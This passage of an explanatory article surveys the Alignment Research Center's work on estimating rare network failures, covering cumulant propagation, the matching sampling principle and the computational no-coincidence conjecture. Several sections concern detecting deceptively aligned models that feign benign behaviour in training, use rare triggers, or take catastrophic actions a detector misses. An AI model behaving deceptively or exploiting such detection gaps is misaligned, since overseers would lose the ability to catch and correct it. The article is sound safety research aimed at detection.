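although a square is never negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z are both closely related to Y. This gives 0.42. Tracking every covariance would also solve the problem at a moderate cost. But similar contradictions arise among higher-order cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues did not know how to avoid them without an exponential slowdown.

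### When a later layer repeats a calculation

Working through a network one layer at a time creates another problem. The Alignment Research Center credits Thomas Read with an example. Let h be a pseudorandom function that returns 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half. The first layer takes an input x and passes on x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The network always outputs 1, because it compares a value with itself.

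A layer-by-layer estimate gives 0.5. After the first layer, the estimator has to summarize the relationship between x and y. If h is complicated enough, no simple summary captures it, so the estimator models y as a coin flip unrelated to x. When the second layer recomputes h(x), the estimator models the result as another independent coin flip, and two independent coin flips match half the time.

The error can become arbitrarily large. If a network makes 30 such comparisons, with a different function for each, and misbehaves when all 30 succeed, it misbehaves on every input. The layer-by-layer estimate is 2^-30, about one in a billion, though a single run of the network would reveal the mistake.

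An estimator can avoid this error only by detecting that both layers compute h(x) and modeling the result as a single coin flip. The Center concludes that an estimator must consider all of a network's layers together. But a probability distribution over all of the network's activations (the values of its units) creates a dilemma, which the Center illustrates with an example from Eric Neyman.

Suppose the distribution includes only combinations of activations that some real input produces. The estimate is then the exact failure probability for some distribution of inputs, so it can be positive only if that distribution includes a failing input. For example, a function might be equally likely to output 1 on none of its N inputs or on exactly one, with no efficient way to tell which. A sensible estimate of p is 1/(2N), but this estimator, like sampling, must usually return zero, because a positive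 estimate would require finding the failing input.

If the distribution also includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, estimates based on it may be badly wrong for a network that checks its own computations, because some of those combinations fail checks that real activations always pass. The Center suggests dropping the distribution and tracking only certain averages, such as means and covariances, even if no distribution could have exactly those values. Cumulant propagation already works this way, which is why it can produce a negative average for a square.

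### Narrower estimators and random networks

Later work has made progress by giving up on a universal estimator. Wu defines a deduction-projection estimator as a calculation with two kinds of steps. Deduction steps are exact, so all of the error comes from projection steps, which replace a complicated intermediate result with the closest member of a simpler family. In the ReLU example, working out the mean and variance is deduction, and replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian is projection. The estimator needs no separate arguments, because choosing the simple family already involves a judgment about which relationships matter.

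This framework makes it easy to compare methods, but if the projections happen layer by layer, the estimator can still miss a repeated calculation. Choosing a better family is also difficult. The Alignment Research Center considers modeling activations as sums of independent features, fitted to stay close to the true distribution. It measures closeness as an average over inputs, so the fit depends mostly on typical ones. The fitting process might therefore leave out a feature that indicates lethal outputs if that feature is almost useless for describing ordinary behavior, even though it could be essential for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

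Wu and colleagues obtain a theoretical guarantee by restricting the networks instead. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, with every weight drawn independently at random. In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically only about 1/√n, so approximating it adds little error when n is large. The variance of a single unit does not shrink as n grows, and neither does the error from approximating it. Their algorithm therefore calculates each unit's own variance and higher moments much more carefully than its interactions with other units. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLUs, they prove that tracking cumulants up to order K makes the mean squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K. Without the more careful calculation for single units, the error stops shrinking as the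 network gets wider.

The guarantee holds only on average over random weights, which have few hidden relationships to miss, so it does not extend to trained networks. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. They expect that finding the structured part will probably require a record of how training produced it.

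## When a guarantee weaker than accuracy is enough

The Alignment Research Center accepts that no efficient method can estimate p accurately for every network. Its researchers look for a weaker standard that an efficient estimator could meet and that would still be enough to detect a model that misbehaves deliberately.

### One failing input or none

A weaker standard has to allow for cases like Eric Neyman's function, which is equally likely to output 1 on none of its N inputs or on exactly one, with no efficient way to tell which. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a suitable distribution over formulas with three variables per clause would behave like this.

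One example is the network that misbehaves when the hash of its 200-bit input equals a fixed target. Suppose the builder flips a coin to decide whether to hash a secret input to get the target or pick the target at random. Almost certainly, exactly one input makes the network misbehave in the first case, and none does in the second.

The true p is either 0 or 1/N, with equal probability, so its average is 1/(2N). For the hash network, that is 2^-201, or about 3 × 10^-61. This estimate is always wrong, but its squared error is 1/(4N²) in both cases. Always answering zero is right half the time and has a squared error of 1/N² otherwise, so its average squared error is 1/(2N²), twice as large. If someone then checks half the inputs and finds no failure, the chance that a failing input exists falls to one third, and the best estimate falls to 1/(3N).

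Some estimators can never give these answers. Suppose an estimator chooses a distribution Q over inputs, possibly different from D, and reports the exact probability that the function outputs 1 on an input drawn from Q. Plain sampling does this with Q uniform over the sampled inputs. If the function always outputs 0, the estimate is 0 for every Q, so the estimator can't return 1/(2N), however much computing power it has.

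A positive estimate proves that the function has a failing input, because Q must then include that input. If an efficient estimator of this kind gave a positive estimate for even a tenth of the functions that have a failing input, we could use it to recognize those functions without ever misclassifying a function that always outputs 0. This would contradict our assumption that no efficient method can tell the two cases apart even slightly better than guessing. The estimator must therefore return zero for almost every function.

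The same argument applies to a distribution over a network's activations if that distribution includes only combinations that real inputs produce. An estimator that answers 1/(2N) must therefore sometimes give a positive probability that a function that always outputs 0 will output 1. It can't correct this inconsistency, because detecting it would mean solving the hard problem.

### Inconsistencies that a network can exploit

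Cumulant propagation allows such inconsistencies because it tracks only averages. The Alignment Research Center mentions another example, the sum-of-squares algorithm, which assigns averages to simple expressions and enforces a limited set of rules, such as that the average of a square is never negative.

An example with three variables shows what these rules can miss. Let x, y and z each be 1 or −1 with average 0, and let the product of each pair have average −1/2. With these averages, the square of any weighted sum of x, y and z has a nonnegative average. For example, the average of (x + y + z)² is 3 − 3 = 0. But no distribution has these averages. If the product of two variables averages −1/2, they differ with probability 3/4, so on average 2.25 of the three pairs would differ. But each variable has only two possible values, so at most two pairs can differ at once. We can see the contradiction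 only by considering all three variables together, and a large network has too many groups of variables to check them all.

Relying on estimated averages can cause false alarms when a network runs consistency checks on its own activations. Suppose a network computes x, y and z and tests whether all three pairs differ, which never happens on real inputs. If an estimator wrongly calculates that 2.25 pairs differ on average, and treats that average as correct, it must assign a probability of at least 25 percent to all three differing. If the network misbehaves only when the test succeeds, the estimator will put the probability of misbehavior at 25 percent or more when it is actually zero.

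Underestimating p is worse. Suppose the network misbehaves whenever 100 separate tests of this kind all fail. It then misbehaves on every input, so p is 1, but an estimator that treats the tests as independent gives an estimate of at most 0.75^100, or about 3 × 10^-13.

The Alignment Research Center concludes that an estimator should give almost no probability to any particular inconsistency. The estimate 1/(2N) meets this condition, because it gives each input only a 1/(2N) chance of being the failing one, and checking any one input barely changes the result. The three-variable example does not meet it, because it gives a single contradiction a probability of at least 25 percent. The Center describes the condition as a goal but does not give a method that guarantees it.

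### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

If we can't require an estimator to be accurate, we can still require that it not make errors it could have predicted. An estimator that always answers zero breaks this rule, because its errors are always underestimates. In "Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators", Christiano and colleagues try to formalize this requirement.

In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations says that our current estimate of a quantity should equal the average of the estimates we expect to have after learning more. If we expected new evidence to raise our estimate, we should have raised it already. For a heuristic estimator G, a quantity Y, and a set of arguments Π that contains a smaller set Π′, the corresponding property is

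G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The outer G is given only the arguments in Π′, and it estimates what G would output given all of Π. In the hash network, suppose the extra argument shows how the builder chose the target. The estimate will then become either 1/N or 0, with equal probability, so the best guess of the later estimate is 1/(2N), which is also the current estimate.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate help to predict the error. For any quantities X and Y, and any subsets Π1 and Π2 of Π,

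G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π1) | Π2) = 0.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. The outer estimator must not have arguments that the inner one lacks, because extra arguments make the inner estimator's errors predictable. For example, let Y be the sum of 20 digits from the square roots of 101 to 120, with an initial estimate of 90, and let X be the first of those digits, with an initial estimate of 4.5. An outer estimator that is given a proof that X is 5 estimates Y as 90.5, so the expected error is 0.5 and the expression equals 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

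Christiano and colleagues identify two problems with these properties. First, an estimator might satisfy them by a trick. When asked to estimate G(Y | Π) using only Π′, it could recognize the form of the question, then calculate and return G(Y | Π′). This would satisfy the first property without making any other estimate more reasonable. Second, even the simplest equation that follows from the properties includes the estimator's own code, so the properties give little guidance to someone designing an estimator who wants to know what it should return for a simple formula.

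Christiano and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this self-reference by measuring errors over a chosen reference class of quantities. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f)X over the class is zero. Adding a multiple of X to f then cannot reduce f's mean squared error. When X is the constant 1, f only has to be right on average, as 1/(2N) is.

This version runs into the same computational limits as accurate estimation. One test case is the average product of several jointly normal variables with mean zero. The answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

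Σ12Σ34 + Σ13Σ24 + Σ14Σ23,

where Σij is the covariance of variables i and j. The number of terms grows extremely fast, but some large groups of terms have a structure that makes them easy to add up, and each of these partial sums is a reasonable predictor of the total. Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the accurate linear combination of two such predictors is #P-hard in general, because the right weights depend on how many terms the two have in common. They also give an efficient method for finding an approximately accurate combination, but its running time increases sharply when the predictors are nearly redundant.

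Their other test case is the permanent of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Presuming independence in different ways gives three estimates:

row estimate = (a + b)(c + d)/2

column estimate = (a + c)(b + d)/2

matrix estimate = (a + b + c + d)²/8.

When the entries are independent standard normal variables, linear regression combines these into

row estimate + column estimate − matrix estimate + 1/2.

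This combination is accurate with respect to all three predictors. But for the matrix with rows (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), it gives about −10.7, although all the entries are positive and the true permanent is 1.01. A combination based on multiplication avoids negative answers for matrices with positive entries, but it is not accurate with respect to the predictors. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to work, and left open whether any formal version of unpredictable errors matches our intuitions about reasonable estimates.

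### Telling a harmful model from a benign one

A safety audit may not need a general theory of reasonable estimates if it only has to distinguish deceptively aligned models from benign ones. The Alignment Research Center calls a model deceptively aligned if it pretends to be benign during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm, and misbehave. A benign model could cause a catastrophe only by accident, and the Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for this to happen at a comparable rate.

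Even a very inaccurate estimator can distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one if their probabilities of misbehaving are far enough apart. Suppose the deceptive model misbehaves with probability 10^-12 and the benign one with probability 10^-40. An estimator that is wrong by at most a factor of ten billion in either direction would give at least 10^-22 for the first and at most 10^-30 for the second.

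The estimator still has to account for why the harmful model misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If each of these is caused by a separate feature of the model that is active on one input in a hundred, treating the features as independent gives p = (1/100)^20 = 10^-40. Now suppose that in the deceptive model, a single internal decision, made on one input in a trillion, switches on all 20 features. Each feature is still active about 1 percent of the time, so an estimator that treats them separately again gives 10^-40. The estimator must identify the common cause to expose the model, but it needs only a rough estimate of how often that cause occurs.

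For worst-case networks, the task is hard even when the gap is wide. With 100 extra inputs, the padded formula network fails at least 10^30 times as often when the formula is satisfiable as when it is not, yet telling the two cases apart is still NP-hard. The Center hopes that a trained model is different, because training is itself an efficient procedure and had access to the information that determined the model's behavior.

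Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a particular formula, and training selected that formula because many assignments satisfy it. An estimate that treats the formula as random could then be far too low. But training had enough information to select the formula, and an estimator that followed training could use that information too. The Center proposes starting with an estimate that treats the network as random and revising that estimate as training changes the network. Whether an estimator can always do this efficiently is a separate question.

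The comparison also depends on the detector C. The Alignment Research Center points out that a detector with a small chance of recognizing each catastrophic action is still useful, because it lowers the harmful model's estimated failure rate without reducing it to zero. But if a deceptive model can identify catastrophic actions that the detector never recognizes, it can take only those and appear benign. False alarms can reverse the comparison, because a benign model that accidentally triggers the detector once in a billion inputs will have a higher estimated failure rate than a deceptive model that slips up once in a trillion.

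Some triggers are so rare that the gap disappears. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and the Alignment Research Center considers a model that behaves catastrophically when its input is one of the number's two prime factors. If D produces random 1,024-bit numbers, the chance of drawing either factor is about 10^-308, far below the 10^-40 we assumed for accidents. The danger would be detectable only if D favored numbers that divide RSA-2048. The Center therefore wants to be able to specify distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from.

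### The matching sampling principle

Before 2025, the Alignment Research Center had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. It then adopted the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always replace random sampling without making the estimate worse.

The principle concerns a family of networks M with parameters θ and treats the detector as part of the network. Each network takes two strings of uniformly random bits, a context c and an input x, and outputs a number. The aim is to estimate the average output over x for a fixed c. This setup also covers realistic inputs, because the first part of the network can be a generator that produces them from random bits.

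The principle states that for every such family there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
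3. It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe how well sampling performs. Averaging N runs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance divided by N, and setting N = 1/ε² gives the bound.

The context prevents the explanation π from simply containing the answer. Without it, π could contain the network's average output and G could copy it, which would satisfy the time and error bounds without using the network's structure. A 100-bit context can take about 10^30 values, each with its own average, and these are far too many to list in a string about as long as the parameters. So π has to contain something that helps G estimate the average for many different contexts.

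The third condition has no formal definition, but Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives it as a rule against ever assuming that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. This rule matters for deceptive models, which behave well on exactly the inputs that testers see.

The same post illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling scores m numbers and divides their total by m. A mechanistic estimator can score the same m numbers, even random ones, but it divides the total by 2^30. This counts every other score as zero, because the estimator has no argument that those scores are similar to the ones it computed. Its estimate therefore stays very close to zero. If the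 scores behave like unrelated coin flips, the true average is typically about 3 × 10^-5 away from zero, so this estimate is far better than one based on 10,000 samples, which is typically off by 0.01. If some hidden regularity made nearly every score 1, the mechanistic estimate would be terrible unless the estimator were given an explanation that included the regularity.

### Why the principle asks only for a match

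The Alignment Research Center argues for the principle using the example of a circuit that takes 100 input bits. By a simple argument, the circuit can be estimated to output 1 on 50 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect this difference. If the circuit's outputs on all 2^100 inputs were unrelated, the difference would be much too large to be a coincidence. It must therefore come from some structure in the circuit, which an explanation could describe.

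For example, the output might depend only on the first ten bits, with the circuit outputting 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that identifies those bits, the estimator would calculate the exact answer by trying every combination, even if there is no deeper reason for the 49 percent.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can try half of the combinations and assume that the other half split evenly. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The mean squared error is therefore four times lower, which is a useful but modest gain. An estimator can't do much better than sampling when the remaining uncertainty comes from random details that no explanation can shorten, so a principle that covers every network can't require more than that.

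### What the bound requires for rare failures

Matching sampling is a weak requirement for tail probabilities, because always answering zero has a smaller mean squared error than N sampled runs whenever N is below 1/p − 1. Suppose the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and leave the context fixed. With N = 1/ε², an answer of zero satisfies the error bound whenever

p ≤ ε²/(1 + ε²).

For small ε, this is almost exactly p ≤ ε². The bound begins to rule out an answer of zero only when the budget of 1/ε² runs reaches about 1/p, which is also when sampling would start to find failures. For p = 10^-10, the bound works out as follows.

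| Budget in runs (1/ε²) | Largest error within the bound | Error relative to p | Does zero satisfy the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-8 | 100 times p | Yes |
| 10^8 | 10^-9 | 10 times p | Yes |
| 10^10 | 10^-10 | Equal to p | No, by a tiny margin |
| 10^12 | 10^-11 | One tenth of p | No |

The principle helps little even in Neyman's example. Suppose the context determines the function, with half of the contexts giving a function that fails on one input out of N and half giving a function that never fails. The variance averaged over contexts is (N − 1)/(2N²). Always answering zero satisfies the bound for budgets up to N − 1 runs, and always answering 1/(2N) satisfies it up to 2(N − 1). The principle therefore distinguishes the sensible estimate, 1/(2N), from zero only when the budget is already large enough to try nearly every input.

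An estimator can satisfy the principle for all networks and all tolerances without being good at tails. Suppose we have an estimator that satisfies it. We can run it with four times the budget, which halves its error, and replace any answer below ε²/3 with zero. The modified estimator returns zero for every p below ε²/10, but for small ε it still satisfies the original bound. If p is above ε², the unmodified answer is at least about p/2, so it is never replaced, and if p is below ε², zero is acceptable. The running time grows only by a constant factor, which the principle allows.

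The bound becomes stricter when a network always fails in certain contexts and never fails in others. The output then has no variance once the context is fixed, so the bound leaves no room for error, and the estimator must recognize almost every dangerous context it receives. If failures are rare in every context, the bound does not guarantee this.

The hoped-for gain on rare failures therefore depends on a further claim, which the Alignment Research Center states separately from the principle. The Center expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to far outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones, at least when ε is not tiny. The reason is that such an estimator has to use whatever structure the explanation describes, and knowing the structure can greatly reduce the need for sampling, as in the Center's example of three independent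 conditions.

This reason is plausible, but it assumes that trained networks' rare failures mostly come from structure of this kind. Hilton acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because an estimator would have to find and use all the structure that training creates. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes larger gains over sampling for rare events than for ordinary averages in wide networks with random weights, but its methods depend on that randomness.

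A stronger conjecture would imply more about tails. Wu and colleagues propose that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has a record of how training or another process selected the network's parameters. Their intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

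"Any procedure" includes importance sampling, which can have a much smaller variance than plain sampling. Suppose half of the draws are failing inputs, in their original proportions, and the other half are not. After reweighting, each draw contributes 2p or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is p². The average of 100 draws is then typically within 10 percent of p, however small p is, and a mechanistic method that matched this would give a useful estimate of a tail probability. But this comparison requires someone to produce representative failing inputs. Nobody can do that for a network that fails on a single hash output, and the best available sampling method still returns zero.

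The Alignment Research Center plans to use its estimates during adversarial training, in which one process adjusts D to make failures more likely while another adjusts the network to make them less likely. This could make some failures likely enough for the basic bound to be useful. If the first process raises p from 10^-10 to 10^-4, a budget of a million runs limits the error to about 10 percent of p. But the first process would then have to find a distribution on which the network fails fairly often. This is easier than finding a failing input only if the distribution can be one that nobody knows how to sample.

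## Whether every surprising network has a short explanation

An estimator that works from a network's structure can succeed only if unlikely behavior has a structural cause. The matching sampling principle assumes this for every network. The idea comes from the no-coincidence principle in pure mathematics, Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens, there is a reason for it.

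The principle helps explain why mathematicians believe things they have not proved. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but most mathematicians expect it. If 3 made up 11 percent of them, that would be an outrageous coincidence, so under the principle there should be a reason for it, and nobody has seen any sign of one. A reason can be a heuristic explanation rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a convincing heuristic explanation for this, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are themselves unproved.

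### A conjecture about reversible circuits

The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits and never gives two inputs the same output. For a circuit on 3n bits, D is the uniform distribution over inputs that end in n zeros, and the target behavior is an output that also ends in n zeros. The surprising property, P, is that none of these inputs produces such an output.

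Suppose the circuit behaves like a random permutation. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each fails with probability 2^-n, nearly independently of the others. The probability that none fails is about

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is roughly 10^-455,000. The Center suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is a random invertible function of three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect even one to have property P by chance. Some have it anyway, and the reason can be obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so it has no failing inputs.

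The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that is short and easy to check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit C and an explanation π, and meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π.

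V must also accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. If the input ends in n zeros, the scrambled part has only 2^n possible values, and each violates P with probability 2^-n. On average one value violates P, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. There may be nothing else that distinguishes the circuits that have P from those that lack it, so V has to accept every circuit of this kind because of the unchanged bits. This is allowed because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

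The Center first tried ordinary circuits, using the property that the circuit always outputs 1. But under some natural distributions, most random circuits have a constant output, so the property is unsurprising. V could also work without explanations by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Reversible circuits avoid both problems. Random reversible circuits seem to behave like random permutations, and for n = 100, sampling would need about 10^30 runs to find an input that violates the property.

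### Why 99 percent matters

The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose no answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, since a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. If NP = coNP, unsatisfiable formulas would also always have short proofs of their unsatisfiability, which most theorists doubt.

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, take any ordinary circuit B that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit C′ that reads three blocks of n bits:

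C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if B(x) = 1

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z with every bit flipped) if B(x) = 0.

If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. So C′ has property P exactly when B is unsatisfiable. (The Center's footnote on this reduction mistakenly has "satisfiable".) An error-free verifier for property P would therefore give every unsatisfiable circuit a short certificate.

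The 99 percent version avoids this problem. V can accept every circuit built like C′, whether or not B is satisfiable, because random circuits almost never have this form. Hilton explains that V only has to use π to detect some feature that makes a circuit look nonrandom in a way that could lead to property P. An unusual mix of gates might be enough. Hilton can therefore accept the conjecture and still expect NP and coNP to differ.

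Settling the conjecture may be very hard. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. A refutation can't consist of an explicit family of circuits and a proof that they all have property P, because V could accept that proof as their explanation. Neyman points out that a refutation could instead show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

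The conjecture appears to be open as of December 2026. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In the Center's experiments on small reversible circuits, the circuits with property P had an obvious structure that explained the property. This may not hold for large circuits.

Hilton describes a simpler setting in which a version of the principle is a theorem. In his example, a random graph has three groups of 10,000 vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is connected with probability 1 percent. A typical graph has about a million triangles, give or take 2,000. For n vertices per group and edge probabilities proportional to 1/√n, any graph with well over n^1.75 triangles (ten million here) has an explanation that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of edges. The verifier almost never accepts one for a random graph. Dmitry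 Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. The Center concluded that these settings were too simple to be a real test of the principle.

### Lowering the error rate

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by the LessWrong user glauberdebona, gives a method for reducing V's 1 percent error rate. Call a circuit a false positive if it has a failing input but V accepts some explanation for the circuit. The failing input and the explanation together certify that the circuit is a false positive, so recognizing false positives is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit has a failing input is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation f such that C is a false positive exactly when f(C) has a failing input.

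The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own explanation. If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) has no failing inputs and V accepts f(C) too. If C is a false positive, f(C) has a failing input, and V may reject f(C).

The argument also needs to assume that V rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of these translated circuits in every round, which glauberdebona calls Reduction-Regularity. If δ is 0.1, 44 rounds reduce the error rate from 1 percent to below 0.01 percent. However, the explanations and the verifier's running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate.

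Glauberdebona, who leans toward thinking the conjecture false, finds the assumption reasonable because translating through another NP-complete problem should erase whatever structure caused V to make mistakes. Hilton saw no clear reason for the assumption to hold, but also found the amplified conjecture plausible, so deriving it from the original would give little reason to doubt the original. Neyman noted that if the resources V needs grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), V could use an ε smaller than one divided by the number of circuits and would never make a mistake. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which Neyman doubts anyone could show easily.

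### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. Such networks must behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson draw the weights from a Gaussian distribution and follow the correlation k between a unit's values on two inputs. If σ is the activation function, the next layer's correlation is

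g(k) = E[σ(z1)σ(z2)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable, and z1 and z2 are two such variables with correlation k. For uncorrelated inputs this gives g(0) = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if σ(z) has mean zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation dies out with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and has this zero mean.

The function tanh qualifies, but the ReLU does not. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, rising toward 1 with further layers. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from each ReLU's output gives it mean zero, and small correlations then shrink by about 27 percent per layer. GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, also needs a constant subtracted.

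These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide networks. With n units per layer, the outputs have further dependence of order 1/n. In random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small, and a network may need to be exponentially wide to match that.

Dunbar and Aaronson state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n, but take no position on whether it is true. The surprising property is that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose coordinates are all negative. As written, this property is not rare. Each of the 2^n inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2^-n, so on average one input does. If the outputs were independent, about 37 percent of random networks would have the property, and V could not accept all of them while rejecting 99 percent of random networks.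 Checking only half of the output coordinates would fix this, because the probability of the property would fall to about e^(-2^(n/2)).

### Facts that may have no reason

A common objection is that some mathematical facts are true without having a short explanation. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader pointed to patterns that hold for an enormous range of numbers before breaking, and to true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. Similarly, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps with no explanation shorter than running it.

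Hilton replies that a reason can be a heuristic argument, so the length of the shortest proof doesn't matter, and that most such facts are not surprising enough to need a reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and none of those needs an explanation. The principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than this kind of counting predicts. Property P is so unlikely that luck should not produce it in any circuit of reasonable size.

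Dmitry Vaintrob left a three-month stay at the Center convinced that its research program made no sense. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob partly retracts this after a conversation with Scott Aaronson, but still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable. For example, one part of a circuit might check cases of the Riemann hypothesis, so that the circuit always outputs 0 if the hypothesis is true. Other circuits could depend in the same way on true statements that have no proof.

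This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation, but less of a problem for the conjecture. V could accept every circuit with a recognizable part of this kind, without determining whether the statement is true, as long as random circuits rarely contain one. Vaintrob also warns that encryption can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without a secret key. The conjecture allows for this too, since π could include the key, but an estimator would still have to find it.

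In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, another former researcher at the Center, calls the principle the cornerstone of the Center's agenda and considers it dubious but possible. Matolcsi worries more about facts that a network learns from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation has to take such regularities as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, a model that is only pretending could go undetected.

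In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to the Center argued more boldly that everything within a purely computational system should have an explanation, including how much losing a queen hurts a chess-playing model's chances. In this view, only facts about an unknown input distribution can go unexplained. A network with a trillion parameters should need a single explanation about as large as the network, plus roughly n extra bits for a very specific question that takes n bits to state.

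Low-probability estimation might avoid the problem of learned facts if D and C are both formally defined, because p is then a purely mathematical quantity. In an earlier reply to Matolcsi, one of the Center's researchers called this the only potential application they had found that might avoid the problem. They did not find it compelling, partly because the model would still have learned from real data.

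### What the conjecture would imply for tail estimation

Even if the conjecture is true, V does not estimate a probability. It accepts every circuit that leaves n bits untouched, although about 63 percent of these circuits have failing inputs. The explanation also might not usefully describe the circuit's structure, because the conjecture requires only that V accept it. And a short explanation can exist even if there is no efficient way to find it.

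Property P also concerns the less dangerous kind of surprise, in which failures are rarer than expected. If a circuit had this property for no reason, an estimator would estimate the failure probability as 2^-n when it was actually zero. For n = 100, that overestimates the risk by about 10^-30.

Failures that are far more common than expected are a greater concern in a safety audit, and short evidence of them exists even without assuming the conjecture. Suppose a network has 1,000 times as many failing inputs as a default estimate predicts. We can add random parity constraints until the default estimate predicts an average of only 1/32 failing inputs that satisfy them all. About 31 should then satisfy them, and the chance that none does is at most about 3 percent. If the default estimate were right, the chance that any does would also be at most about 3 percent. A single failing input that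 satisfies the constraints is therefore strong evidence that the default estimate is too low. But finding one requires solving a search problem, which a structural estimator is supposed to avoid.

The Alignment Research Center says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture is false. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect AI models to contain some. But the conjecture could fail because of a flaw in its wording, or because every verifier misses a few extremely rare circuits that training never produces, and neither failure would imply that AI models contain inscrutable circuits.

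## Whether an explanation can be found, and what cryptography rules out

A network can have a short explanation that no efficient method can find. For example, cryptographic functions can hide the reason for a rare failure inside a random-looking string. The NP-hardness results concern only the worst networks and leave open whether an estimator could be accurate on most networks. Cryptography gives a stronger result, because a simple program can generate networks for which no efficient estimator is right much more than half the time.

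### Two targets that look the same

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from a truly random one. Let G be a generator that turns 100 bits into 200. A network stores a 200-bit string y and outputs 1 when its 100-bit input x satisfies G(x) = y. The input distribution D is uniform over the 2^100 inputs.

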